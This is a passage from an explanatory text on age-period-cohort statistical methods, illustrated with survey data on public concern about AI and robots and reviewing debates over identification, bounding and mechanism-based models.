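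A generational explanation would cover these worries as well as those about jobs. People born since about 1997 may have come to distrust AI because they encountered it at school, in friendships and at the start of their careers, and they may keep that distrust. But most of the under-30s of 2026 were already adults in 2024, when under-30s were the least concerned age group. If their distrust is a lasting generational trait, much of it formed within those two years.

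The two explanations make different predictions about the people who were 18 to 29 in 2026 and will be 28 to 39 in 2036:

- **Life stage:** Their concern should ease as they settle into careers. The next group of young adults should be just as worried if entry-level hiring looks equally threatening. People of 45 who are looking for work in a new field should share some of the worry now.
- **Generation:** They should remain more concerned than people born in the 1980s were at the same ages, even after they find secure work. A 29-year-old with a steady job should already be about as worried as a 22-year-old who is looking for one, if both had similar experiences of AI.

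Pew's fixed age brackets will be slow to show which is right. Over two years, only two of the 20 birth years in the 30-to-49 group change. If 55% of the newcomers were concerned, in a group that would otherwise be at 51%, the group's figure would rise by 0.4 points, far less than the margin of error. Regrouping respondents by birth year would be more informative. In *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, Fosse and Winship (2023) develop Ryder's proposal that researchers compare "cohort careers", the paths that different cohorts follow over the life cycle.

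### Dividing the national change

The turnover calculation for young adults is a special case of a more general method. In 1989, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who co-wrote the study of American women's voter turnout, published a way to use repeated cross-sections to separate turnover from changes of mind. His later paper *Where does social change come from?* applied this kind of analysis to American attitudes about gender roles from 1972 to 1988.

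In its simplest form, the method fits a straight-line model to individual answers from all the surveys, with survey year and birth year as the two predictors:

**answer = constant + *b*₁ × survey year + *b*₂ × birth year**

The first slope, *b*₁, is the change per calendar year among people born in the same year. Multiplying it by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the *change within cohorts*. The second slope, *b*₂, is the difference between people born a year apart who answer on the same date. Multiplying it by the change in the population's average birth year gives the contribution of turnover.

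A rough version needs only two rounded slopes from the Pew series. Across the six surveys, the oldest group was on average 13.3 points more concerned than the youngest. The two groups' typical ages are about 50 years apart, so the difference within a survey is 0.27 points per year of age, or roughly **0.25 points per year of age**. National concern rose from 37% to 52% between 2021 and 2026, an average of **3 points per calendar year**.

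Concern was 0.25 points higher for each additional year of age, so it was 0.25 points lower for each later birth year, and *b*₂ is −0.25. If the age mix of the adult population stays about the same, its average birth year moves forward by one year each year. On that assumption, turnover lowered national concern by an estimated 0.25 points a year, or 1.25 points over five years. Since concern rose by 15 points in total, change within cohorts must have added 16.25 points.

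Turnover matters more for some other attitudes. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* applies a similar method to the decline in support for laws against interracial marriage and finds that turnover and change within cohorts both contributed. It also includes an interaction term, negligible in that example, for cases in which the cohorts whose share of the population changes are also the ones whose views change most.

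Firebaugh's two components are not the same as age, period and cohort effects. Change within cohorts mixes age and period effects. Turnover mixes cohort and age effects, because new adults differ from the people they replace in both birth year and age. If *π* is the period trend, meaning the steady change per calendar year that reaches everyone, the two Pew slopes can be written as:

***α* − *γ* = 0.25** and ***π* + *γ* = 3**

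These figures are averages over a period of uneven change. The slope with age ranged from about 0.4 points per year of age in 2024 to less than 0.1 in 2026, and almost all of the national rise happened in eight months. The averages help show how the three trends fit together, but extending them to 2040 would be a mistake.

### Robots in Europe, 2012 to 2017

Europeans' views of robots shifted quickly several years before ChatGPT. Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed three rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, from March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Interviewers spoke face to face with 80,396 people aged 15 and older in 27 countries, and each round used a new sample.

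Three questions about robots in general formed a scale from 0 to 9, with higher scores meaning more favourable views. The average fell from 6.20 to 6.01 and then to 5.79. Gnambs and Appel note that the total decline, 0.21 standard deviations, is about as large as the average effect of interventions designed to change attitudes.

Comfort with having a robot assist at work, measured on a separate scale from 0 to 9, fell further, by 0.30 standard deviations. Almost all of that drop came after 2014, when comfort fell from 5.00 to 4.17. But Europeans became slightly more comfortable with a robot performing surgery on them over the full five years. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news coverage of robots replacing workers may have contributed to the decline, but they did not test this.

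Cohort turnover cannot explain the decline. Older people viewed robots slightly less favourably in 2017, by roughly 0.14 points for every ten years of age, judging from the published correlation. Replacing older people with younger ones would therefore have raised the average, by less than 0.1 points over five years. The average instead fell by about 0.4 points, so average favourability within cohorts must have fallen slightly more. As in the Pew series, most of the change occurred among people who were in the population throughout.

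Gnambs and Appel also concluded that a person's own age had little influence on attitudes to robots. After they adjusted for sex, education, employment and survey year, ten years of age made a difference of only 0.01 points on the general scale. But some of these adjustments may remove part of the age and cohort effects. Older Europeans had spent fewer years in education, a cohort difference that may shape their views of robots, and many had stopped working, which is part of growing older. Even after the adjustments, the figure shows only that *α* and *γ* were nearly equal, not that both were zero.

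## Why statistics alone cannot separate the three trends

Pew's surveys give two average slopes for American concern about AI, 0.25 points per year of age and 3 points per calendar year, but researchers want to estimate three trends, those of age, period and cohort. Since the 1970s they have proposed many statistical models to recover all three, and critics have argued for almost as long that no model can.

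### The standard model

Most of these methods start from a model that Karen Mason and colleagues published in 1973:

**outcome = constant + age effect + period effect + cohort effect + error**

Every age, survey date and birth cohort has its own effect, and the error covers whatever is particular to one respondent. If each effect follows a straight line, the model becomes:

**outcome = constant + *α* × age + *π* × survey year + *γ* × birth year + error**

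As before, *α*, *π* and *γ* are the age, period and cohort slopes. Take any number *v*, add it to the age slope and the cohort slope, and subtract it from the period slope. Each person's predicted answer changes by:

***v* × age + *v* × birth year − *v* × survey year = *v* × (age + birth year − survey year) = 0**

Age plus birth year equals the survey year, so the bracket is zero for everyone. The model therefore makes the same predictions and fits equally well whatever the value of *v*. More respondents or more surveys would not help, because the bracket would be zero for every new answer too.

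### Two stories that fit equally well

Pew's two slopes fit a pure ageing explanation and a pure cohort explanation equally well. In the ageing explanation, birth year makes no difference, concern rises by 0.25 points with each year of age, and events add 3 points a year at every age. In the cohort explanation, growing older changes nothing, events add 3.25 points a year, and people born one year later are 0.25 points less concerned throughout their lives. Setting *v* to −0.25 turns the ageing explanation into the cohort explanation.

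The table works out what each story predicts for the comparisons that repeated surveys allow.

| Difference in concern | Ageing story | Cohort story |
|---|---|---|
| 60-year-olds minus 20-year-olds, same survey | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | 40 × 0.25 = 10 |
| 40-year-olds in 2026 minus 40-year-olds in 2021 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 3.25 − 5 × 0.25 = 15 |
| People born in 1980, 2026 minus 2021 | 5 × 0.25 + 5 × 3 = 16.25 | 5 × 3.25 = 16.25 |

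If period change stopped after 2026, so that no event moved opinion any further, the ageing and cohort stories would lead to different outcomes. In the ageing story, people who were 30 in 2026 would be 10 points more concerned by the age of 70. National concern would stay at 52% as long as the population's mix of ages stayed the same, because each new group of young adults would start where the previous one had. In the cohort story, nobody would change their mind again, but national concern would fall by a quarter of a point a year, reaching 42% in 2066, as less concerned cohorts replaced more concerned ones.

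Even then, an analyst in 2066 would have to know that period change had stopped. If national concern were still 52%, the cohort story could still be true, provided events had kept adding 0.25 points a year, just enough to cancel the effect of turnover. Every survey would then show the same results as under the ageing story.

A third solution has no period effect. Concern rises by 3.25 points with each year of age, and each birth year starts 3 points above the one before. This is not credible, because a cohort would have to gain 130 points between the ages of 30 and 70 on a scale that ends at 100. But the solution fits the five years of surveys as well as the other two do, so the reason for rejecting it comes from outside the data.

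### What holds whatever the value of *v*

The two equations from the Pew series, *α* − *γ* = 0.25 and *π* + *γ* = 3, hold in every solution because *v* cancels out. Adding them shows that the age and period slopes always sum to 3.25, which is the yearly change within a cohort. Fosse and Winship picture the possible solutions as a line through a three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each slope. Anyone who knew one slope could calculate the other two.

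The line also rules out some theories. If the trends are steady, Americans cannot be growing less concerned as they age while later cohorts are more concerned than earlier ones, because the age slope is always 0.25 above the cohort slope.

Describing how cohorts change and how they differ does not require a value of *v* either. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, calls this kind of description "cohort analysis" and uses "age-period-cohort analysis" for attempts to find a unique effect for each of the three. The statement "concern within cohorts rose by 3.25 points a year" is cohort analysis and is safe to make, whereas "getting older made people more concerned" claims a unique effect of age.

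Surveys can also identify departures from a straight line. National concern rose by about 1 point a year up to December 2022, then at a rate of about 21 points a year over the next eight months. A different *v* would change both rates by the same amount, so the difference of about 20 points a year stays the same. *Age-period cohort models* (Fannon and Nielsen, 2018) gives a similar example from economics. Researchers can gauge the financial crisis's effect on consumption without knowing any of the three slopes, by comparing the change from 2008 to 2009 with the change from 2007 to 2008.

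Curves need more careful interpretation than sudden jumps, because the same bend can fit very different descriptions of growing older. Suppose concern in middle age lies above a straight line drawn from youth to old age. If the age slope is zero, concern rises until middle age and then falls. If the slope is steeply positive, concern rises throughout life, but more slowly after middle age.

Forecasts that extend all three straight lines are identified too. Under both stories, concern among 40-year-olds will be 12 points higher in 2030 than in 2026. Fannon and Nielsen suggest such forecasts for questions like how many children will need school places. They are of little use for concern about AI, because a rise of 3 points a year would push national concern above 100% after 2042.

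### Dropping a term or setting two groups equal

To report a single answer, a researcher has to choose *v*, openly or not. According to Fosse and Winship, the most common way is to leave out one of the three terms. With Pew's slopes, omitting the cohort term gives the ageing story, omitting the age term gives the cohort story, and omitting the period term gives the solution in which concern rises by 3.25 points with each year of age. Leaving out a term assumes that its slope is zero and that it has no bends or jumps. Researchers can check only the second assumption against the data.

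Mason and colleagues suggested a constraint that looks much weaker. The researcher keeps all three terms and assumes that two neighbouring groups, such as adjacent ages or survey dates, have the same effect. This makes the equations solvable, but it also fixes all three slopes, because setting the difference between two neighbours to zero determines *v* for all the other groups.

In the Pew series, the estimated age and cohort slopes change sign depending on which period effect the analyst assumes to be zero. An analyst might assume no period effect between August 2023 and August 2024, when national concern fell from 52% to 51%. People of a given age in 2024 were born a year later than people of that age in 2023, so if age and cohort effects are linear, the cohort slope must be −1 to account for the fall, and the age slope must be −0.75. If the analyst instead assumes no period effect between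 November 2021 and December 2022, when concern rose from 37% to 38%, the same reasoning gives a cohort slope of about 0.9 and an age slope of about 1.2.

For people born 50 years apart, the 2023–24 assumption implies that the later-born are 50 points less concerned, while the 2021–22 assumption implies that they are 46 points more concerned. The two models fit all six surveys equally well, and sampling error alone could have produced either of the one-point changes they are based on. Fosse and Winship quote an earlier critic, Willard Rodgers, who warned that such a constraint "seems trivial" but is "exquisitely precise", so that small errors in it have very large effects.

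Theory can occasionally justify an equality constraint. Fosse and Winship cite a tuberculosis study in which Mason and Herbert Smith had substantive grounds for treating the effects of ages 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 as equal. In most studies, however, Fosse and Winship found the choice of constraint arbitrary. They add that imposing several constraints usually produces a model that the data can contradict, which a single constraint never does.

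In 1976 the sociologist Norval Glenn called attempts to separate the three effects statistically a "futile quest". By 2005 he was describing the continued search for a mechanical technique as "one of the most bizarre instances in the history of science" of people trying to do the logically impossible. *Another 'futile quest'?* (Bell and Jones, 2014) quotes the later passage.

### The intrinsic estimator

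In the 2000s Fu, Yang, Land and others developed the intrinsic estimator, which spares researchers from choosing a constraint by hand. *The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (Yang, Schulhofer-Wohl and colleagues, 2008) argues for the method with a simulation and a real example. Of all the solutions that fit equally well, the estimator selects the one with the smallest sum of squared age, period and cohort effects. The sum leaves out the last group of each, whose effect is determined by the others.

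In *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach*, Luo (2013) illustrated this with a small invented dataset of three age groups, three periods and five cohorts. The table gives three of the solutions as slopes from one group to the next.

| Solution | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 2.5 |
| C | 8 | −9 | 10.5 |

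All three solutions produce the same nine values, from 6 to 14. The intrinsic estimator returns solution A. If solution B were true, and growing older made no difference, the estimator would still give an estimate that the outcome falls by 2 points from each age group to the next. The data do not make small effects more likely to be true than large ones.

Luo also showed that the hidden constraint depends on how many age groups, periods and cohorts the dataset contains. For example, if six annual surveys of people aged 18 to 77 had the Pew slopes of exactly 0.25 and 3, the intrinsic estimator would give an age slope of 0.14 and a cohort slope of −0.11. It would therefore attribute a little over half of the difference between young and old to ageing. If the same trends continued for 20 annual surveys, the estimates would be 0.21 and −0.04, and more than four-fifths of the difference would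 appear to come from ageing, even though the way people form their views had not changed.

Even the way a researcher codes the categories affects the result. Statistical software needs a baseline for each set of effects, such as the average of all ages or the youngest age, and in most models this choice is harmless. *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends* (te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues, 2016) found that the method's estimates of American death rates were highly sensitive to it. According to Fosse and Winship, the mathematical appendix to *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (Luo, Hodges and colleagues, 2016) shows that an estimator of this type can return any solution on the line, depending on the coding.

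Part of the dispute is about the word "unbiased", which supporters of the intrinsic estimator use to describe its estimates. Fosse and Winship explain that, in the technical sense, this means that the average estimate over many random samples equals the figure the same estimator would give for the whole population. That figure is only one point on the line of solutions, and the true slopes may be elsewhere on it. Many users have nevertheless taken "unbiased" to mean that the estimates are right on average.

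Yang and Land (2013), replying to Luo, denied ever presenting the method as a "holy grail" or "magic bullet". They said they had made clear when a model with all three effects is appropriate, and that the same conditions apply to any estimator of such a model. But a researcher can have good reasons to include all three effects without having any reason to prefer one value of *v*. Held and Riebler (2013), commenting on Luo's paper, attributed much of the confusion to a common misconception that the problem is a shortcoming of current statistical methods.

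The method remains in use. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C*, for example, recommends it on the grounds that its estimates do not depend on "arbitrary classical constraints". But the method replaces a constraint that readers can see and question with one that most will not notice.

### Hierarchical models

Yang and Land proposed another approach in 2006, the hierarchical age-period-cohort model. It treats age as a characteristic of the individual, and survey dates and birth cohorts as contexts that many individuals share. The model represents the age effect as a smooth curve and the period and cohort effects as *random effects*, each assumed to be a separate draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Because age has a different mathematical form from the other two, software can estimate all three together. Bell and Jones quote Yang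 and Land as writing that the approach "completely avoids" the identification problem.

The assumption about random effects determines the answer by pulling the period and cohort effects toward zero. A dataset usually has many more cohorts than survey dates, so a steady slope across the cohorts requires larger deviations from zero than the same slope across the dates. The model therefore tends to produce a cohort slope close to zero. Fosse and Winship fitted the model to American data from 1972 to 2016 on trust in other people, political independence and vocabulary, and in all three cases the cohort effects fluctuated around a flat line. Given the Pew trends, the model would probably produce estimates close to the ageing explanation, whichever explanation was true.

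Bell and Jones tested the model on artificial data with known trends. For each of seven scenarios, they generated 1,000 datasets of 20,000 people aged 20 to 60 who answered between 1990 and 2010. The model worked well when neither periods nor cohorts had a trend. But when they set the age and cohort slopes to 0.1 and the period slope to zero, the model estimated a period slope of 0.1 and no trend in age or cohort, even though they had started its calculations at the correct values. These errors follow the same arithmetic of *v* as before, with *v* equal to −0.1.

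Researchers often put cohorts into five-year groups to try to solve the problem. In the simulation, this produced the same error on average and made individual results less predictable. Some runs gave slopes of −0.2 for age, 0.3 for period and −0.2 for cohort, with the wrong sign on two of the three. Grouping worked only when the true cohort differences matched the model's five-year groups. A researcher studying AI attitudes would have to know, for instance, that people born from 2000 to 2004 share one outlook and that a different one begins with those born in 2005.

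In *Clarifying hierarchical age–period–cohort models* (2015), Reither, Land and colleagues replied to a later critique by Bell and Jones that used artificial data on obesity. They objected that Bell and Jones had invented algebraic trends that violated the model's assumptions, whereas real data come from history and society. They also argued that a careful analyst would have looked at plots and fit statistics before including all three effects. To demonstrate this, they recreated 100 of the artificial datasets. One standard fit statistic favoured a model with age and cohort curves and no period effect in 94 of them, and another in 89. That simpler model recovered the true pattern.

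The reply reasonably argues for checking the data before fitting a complicated model. Fit statistics can detect a bend or a jump because models with and without one make different predictions, but they cannot distinguish the ageing explanation from the cohort explanation, because both make the same predictions. Bell and Jones had already confirmed this in a simulation where two models with very different slopes received identical fit scores. Plots have the same limit. If average opinion stays flat from survey to survey, the period and cohort slopes add up to zero, but they may be large and opposite.

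The problem also arises when the true trends are irregular. Any trend consists of a straight-line part and departures from it, and *v* can shift the straight-line part without changing the departures. Reither and colleagues agreed that the usual models fail when effects are exactly linear. With irregular trends, the failure is harder to see because the estimated bends and jumps may be right even when the slopes are wrong.

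Bell and Jones still see a use for the hierarchical model. If the researcher handles the trends separately, with an explicit assumption, the model can identify single periods or cohorts that stand out from their neighbours, such as the unusually high American turnout in the 1960 election. It could also help test whether people who were at school when ChatGPT came out differ from those born just before and just after them.

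### Redefining the cohort effect

Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, take a different approach. They argue that the standard model fails because it rests on the wrong idea of a cohort effect. In their reading of Ryder, cohorts become different when social change affects people of different ages differently and the consequences last. An event that moved everyone equally would leave no mark on any particular cohort. They therefore drop the separate cohort term and define a cohort effect as an *interaction* between age and period, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other:

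**outcome = constant + age effect + period effect + (age × period) deviation + error**

In a table with ages as rows and survey dates as columns, the constant, the row effect and the column effect predict a value for each cell. A cell's deviation is the difference between its actual value and the predicted one. A cohort moves diagonally through the table as it ages, so the deviations along one diagonal describe that cohort. The analyst first tests whether the table contains any deviations beyond chance, and then which cohorts have them. Finally, the analyst averages each cohort's deviations and checks whether they grow, shrink or stay the same as its members get older. Unlike the standard model, this method does not assume that a cohort effect stays the same for life.

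Luo and Hodges tried it on American women's participation in the labour force from 1990 to 2017, using about 1.2 million survey records for white women and 181,000 for black women. White women born around 1950 to 1960 worked or looked for work more than their age and the survey year would predict, and the gap widened as they got older. Those born around 1965 to 1980 participated less than predicted, and that gap also widened. Few cohorts of black women departed from the predicted pattern.

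The redefinition avoids the identification problem but hides steady cohort trends. In the pure cohort story, people born in each year are 0.25 points less concerned about AI than those born the year before, and the gap lasts for life. A table of concern by age and date would contain no deviations, because the row and column effects would absorb the whole trend. The model would give an age slope of 0.25, a period slope of 3 and no cohort effect. Those are the slopes of the ageing story, so a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that ageing makes people more concerned.

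Luo and Hodges accept this. They say the model is not meant to recover the effects in the standard model, which they consider ill-defined. Yet their model can miss a steady trend that arises in the way Ryder described. Suppose that for decades each year's new adults have been slightly more at ease with computers than the last, and have stayed that way, while older people's views have not changed. The change would affect only the young, and it would last, but the table would again contain no deviations. The model can detect such a process only where it starts, stops or changes speed. This limit is somewhat less of a problem for AI, because a formative effect of chatbots would start among the young people of the 2020s and break with the earlier trend.

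Luo and Hodges also acknowledge that defining a period effect as an interaction between age and cohort would fit the data exactly as well. They define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period instead, for theoretical reasons. According to Columbia University's guide to the subject, epidemiologists also think of cohort effects this way, but most age-period-cohort methods follow sociologists in treating them as independent effects.

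The Pew figures contain large deviations of the kind the model is designed to detect. When each age group and survey is weighted equally, adults under 30 were 4.8 points less concerned in 2024 than the row and column effects predict, and 8.4 points more concerned in 2026. People aged 50 to 64 went from 3 points above the prediction to almost 9 below it. These reversals fit one half of Ryder's idea, that events affect the young and the old differently. The other half is that the difference persists, and two years is too short to tell whether it does.

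When the age pattern in the data reverses between dates, Luo and Hodges advise against treating the average age and period effects as general patterns. Like Ryder, they suggest comparing the paths of separate cohorts instead. An analyst would need each respondent's answers and exact age to do this with the Pew series.

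## Setting limits on each trend and measuring its causes

Every set of slopes on a line fits the Pew surveys, but much of that line is implausible. For example, nobody expects ageing to add 3.25 points of concern a year. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, use judgements of this kind to narrow the possible answers. The researcher sets a limit on one of the three effects and works out the range this leaves for each of the other two. The ends of each range are its *bounds*.

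The calculation uses only the combinations of slopes that surveys do reveal. In the Pew series, the age and period slopes add up to 3.25 points a year, and the age slope is 0.25 above the cohort slope. If the age slope lies between a lowest value *L* and a highest value *H*, then:

**3.25 − *H* ≤ *π* ≤ 3.25 − *L*** and ***L* − 0.25 ≤ *γ* ≤ *H* − 0.25**

A researcher can limit the size of a slope, as here, or only its sign. They can also limit the shape of a whole effect, because the data show where the effect bends but not its slope. In an invented example from Fosse and Winship, the age effect drops by 2 units relative to a straight line from age 35 to age 40, and no drop between other neighbouring ages is larger. If a researcher assumes on theoretical grounds that the outcome never falls with age, the age slope must be at least 2 units per age group to cancel that drop.

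### Homicide arrests

Fosse and Winship applied the method to FBI figures on homicide arrests among American men aged 10 to 64, from 1980 to 2012. In the units of their model, the age and period slopes added up to −3.2, and the period and cohort slopes to −1.8.

The first assumption was the "age-crime curve", in which violence rises through adolescence, peaks at ages 20 to 24 and then falls. This put the age slope between −2.9 and 0, the period slope between −3.2 and −0.3, and the cohort slope between −1.5 and 1.4. Arrests had therefore fallen over time for reasons other than age and cohort, but men born later could have been either more or less violent than men born earlier.

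The second assumption came from the history of crack cocaine, which many researchers blame for violence in the 1980s and early 1990s. Fosse and Winship assumed that the period effect did not fall continuously between 1980–84 and 1990–94. With this addition, the cohort slope had to lie between −1.5 and −0.7, and they concluded that homicide had declined mainly because later cohorts were less violent. (The bounds they print for age and period at this step cannot all be right, since the two slopes must add up to −3.2. The cohort bounds imply about −2.9 to −2.15 for age and −1.05 to −0.3 for period.)

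The sign of the cohort slope depends entirely on the second assumption, which readers can see and dispute. For instance, if crack raised violence mainly among young men, it would be wrong to assume that the period effect is equal at all ages.

### Bounds on concern about AI

The table applies the formulas to the Pew slopes, starting with a tight limit on the age slope and then loosening it. All figures are in points per year.

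| Assumed age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.05 to 3.45 | −0.45 to −0.05 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.75 to 3.75 | −0.75 to 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.25 to 4.25 | −1.25 to 0.75 |
| −1.67 to 1.67 | 1.58 to 4.92 | −1.92 to 1.42 |

The period slope is large and positive in every row, and would reach zero only if ageing added 3.25 points a year. The sign of the cohort slope is much harder to determine, because that slope is negative only if the age slope is below 0.25 points a year. If the age slope is limited to half a point a year in either direction, people born 40 years later could be anywhere from 30 points less concerned to 10 points more concerned than their elders.

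The last row follows from the answer scale alone. A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a steady age slope from age 18 to 78 cannot exceed about 1.67 points a year in either direction. If straight lines describe these five years, the average period slope was therefore at least 1.58 points a year.

A limit of half a point a year needs outside evidence. It allows ageing to change concern by 20 points between the ages of 30 and 70, as much as the widest gap between the youngest and oldest groups in any of the six surveys. That gap does not justify the limit, because it reflects the age slope minus the cohort slope, and two large slopes, such as 2 and 1.75, can produce a small gap. Long records of how people's views of earlier technologies changed as they aged would be a better basis.

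*Setting bounds on age, period, and cohort effects using observed data* proposes taking the limits from the data, and applies this method to American homicide arrests from 1964 to 2019. Each date has its own pattern by age, and over a long enough span, different cohorts shape each pattern. The true age trend then probably lies between the steepest and the flattest pattern. For AI, the same reasoning would put the age slope between 0.08, the slope within the 2026 survey, and 0.4, the slope within the 2024 survey. But those surveys covered nearly the same cohorts, so a steady cohort trend would have distorted all their slopes in the same direction, and the true age slope could easily lie outside this range.

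Assumptions about direction can also give narrow bounds. If people do not become less concerned as they age, and people born later are no more concerned than people born earlier, then the age slope must lie between 0 and 0.25, the period slope between 3 and 3.25, and the cohort slope between −0.25 and 0. However, the second assumption rules out a more concerned younger generation, which is one of the possibilities under investigation.

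Limits on a trend's shape are risky with so few surveys. For example, a seemingly reasonable limit is that events since 2021 have never made Americans less concerned about AI. National concern fell from 51% to 50% in the ten months before June 2025, a rate of 1.2 points a year. Under this limit, cohort turnover must have caused the fall, so the cohort slope would have to be −1.2 or lower. That would imply a difference of at least 60 points between people born 50 years apart, based on a one-point dip that sampling error could have produced. A shape limit depends on the largest single step in the data, which is often the step most affected by chance. Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the data first.

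Sampling error also affects the bounds. If it shifted the 15-point national rise by 2.5 points, the yearly figure would be off by half a point, and the range for the period slope in the second row would widen to between 2.25 and 4.25. The cohort range would barely change, because it depends on the age gap averaged over six surveys. More respondents would therefore do little to show whether the cohort slope is positive or negative.

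### When one period effect is not enough

These calculations assume that an event changes everyone's concern by the same amount, whatever their age or birth year. Such a model is *additive*, meaning that each predicted answer is the sum of separate age, period and cohort effects. The American figures for 2024 to 2026 do not fit this model, because concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 but fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64.

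In an additive model, the period effect would have been the same for both groups. Each group also covered the same ages at both dates, so the 25-point difference would have to come from the birth years that entered and left. That was two of the 12 in the younger group and two of the 15 in the older one. Suppose that newcomers to the younger group were *D* points more concerned than the people they replaced, comparing them at the same age and date, and that newcomers to the older group were *D* points less concerned than the people they replaced. Then:

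**(2/12 + 2/15) × *D* = 25, so *D* ≈ 83**

People born around 2007 would have to be 83 points more concerned than people born around 1995, and people born around 1975 would have to be 83 points less concerned than people born around 1960. In June 2026, the most and least concerned age groups were 12 points apart. The 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, but even a 17-point difference would require *D* to be 57 points. Differences this large between people born 12 to 15 years apart are not credible, so the period effect must have varied with age or birth year.

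The bounds can still help if applied to each age group separately. From 2021 to 2026, concern rose by about 4.8 points a year among under-30s and 1.2 points a year among people aged 50 to 64. If the cohort slope lies between −0.75 and 0.25, the period slope was between 4.55 and 5.55 for the younger group and between 0.95 and 1.95 for the older one. The period slope was then positive for both groups but several times larger for the younger one.

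These averages hide the fact that the age groups moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the same range of cohort slopes implies a period effect of 15.5 to 17.4 points for under-30s and −9.5 to −7.6 points for people aged 50 to 64. These ranges are narrow, even though the long-run cohort slope is uncertain, because a steady cohort trend shifts an age group's average only slightly in 22 months.

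It is harder to tell whether the period effect varied with age or with birth year, because the people under 30 in those two years were also the people born since the mid-1990s. Adding an interaction term to the model does not solve this problem. Fosse and Winship warn in their review of age-period-cohort methods that each interaction added to the standard model leaves one more quantity that the data cannot determine.

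### Measuring the paths

Bounds depend on a judgement about how strong an effect could be. Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, instead measure the causes that age, period and cohort stand for. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *front-door criterion*, which he illustrated with smoking and cancer. An unmeasured genetic factor might lead people to smoke and also give them cancer, so comparing smokers with non-smokers could mislead. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, a researcher can estimate how much smoking increases tar, then how much tar increases cancer among people who smoke the same amount, and multiply the two estimates.

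The same idea can separate age, period and cohort because their consequences, such as having a job, are not tied together by arithmetic. Winship and Harding showed that it is enough to measure every path through which *one* of the three affects the outcome. The other two can then enter the model as ordinary variables.

They tried this on political alienation, using 1,705 married white American men surveyed in six presidential election years from 1956 to 1980. The men said whether they agreed that public officials did not care much what people like them thought. A simple model with one path each for age, period and cohort fitted the data badly. A fuller model, which added the Watergate scandal and whether the president was a Republican, among other things, passed the tests of fit.

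Winship and Harding then compared men born in 1936–39 and surveyed in 1976 with men born in 1908–11 and surveyed in 1960. On the model's scale of alienation, the period effect was 0.89, the cohort effect −0.16 and the age effect 0.01. The cohort effect worked mainly through education, since men born later had more schooling and better-educated men felt less alienated. Conventional models fitted to the same data gave cohort effects from −0.59 to 1.09.

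The period paths in this model are weaker evidence of causes than they appear. "Watergate" is just a marker for the surveys of 1976 and 1980, so its estimated effect would include the effects of anything else that had changed since 1968, such as the end of the Vietnam War. In a study of AI, a variable for "after ChatGPT" would have the same weakness, because it would name a cause without measuring anyone's exposure to it.

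### A sketch for AI, and the missing path

Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, advise choosing the variable with the weakest effect on the outcome, because a missing path then biases the estimates less. For concern about AI, this rules out period. If measures of news exposure and chatbot use accounted for only half of a period slope of 3 points a year, the age and cohort slopes would each be 1.5 points too high.

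Age is a better choice. As people get older they finish their education, enter and leave employment, and change how they use chatbots and follow the news. A survey repeated over several years would need to record all four, and the main equation would be:

**concern = constant + effects of employment, education, chatbot use and news exposure + *π* × survey year + *γ* × birth year + error**

Separate equations would estimate how each of the four factors changes with age. The age slope would be the sum of these changes, each multiplied by that factor's effect on concern.

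It makes sense to include employment and education because a European Commission survey found fears of displacement highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). Chatbot use is more difficult because it differs by age, rises from year to year, and may also depend on when a person was born. AI use at work is rising too. The Next Web (2026) reported that 21% of American workers used it in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. An equation for chatbot use that includes age, survey year and birth year has the same identification problem as the original equation for concern. The researcher would have to leave out one of the three, perhaps by assuming that birth year makes no difference once age and survey year are known. Bijlsma and colleagues write that the untestable assumptions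 "move to the mediator stage", where a *mediator* is a variable on the path from cause to outcome.

An unmeasured path causes a more basic problem. Suppose the true slopes are 0.35 for age, 2.9 for period and 0.1 for cohort, so people born later really are slightly more concerned. The four measured paths account for 0.05 of the age slope. The other 0.3 comes from something the survey did not record, such as a growing distrust of new things. Because age equals survey year minus birth year, the model will credit the missing part to the other two variables:

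**0.3 × age = 0.3 × survey year − 0.3 × birth year**

The estimates will be 0.05 for age, 3.2 for period and −0.2 for cohort. Omitting one path reverses the sign of the cohort slope. A test of fit cannot reveal the error, because omitting a path with a steady effect leaves no bend or jump to detect.

Bijlsma and colleagues simulated deaths from heart disease in 1,000 datasets of 100,000 people each. Period affected deaths through body weight, smoking, statins and a fourth path that stood for everything unmeasured. When they left out the fourth path, the estimates for age, period and cohort were all wrong. The cohort estimate had the largest relative error because the true effect was weak, and it came out strongly negative.

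In another simulation, a gene affected body weight, smoking and the risk of death. Failing to account for the gene again distorted all three effects, and by more than leaving out a path did. AI surveys could easily have a similar problem. People who enjoy new technology are probably more likely to use chatbots and less likely to worry about AI, even if using chatbots does nothing to reassure them. Worry about AI may also keep people from using chatbots. In either case, the model would exaggerate how much chatbot use lowers concern.

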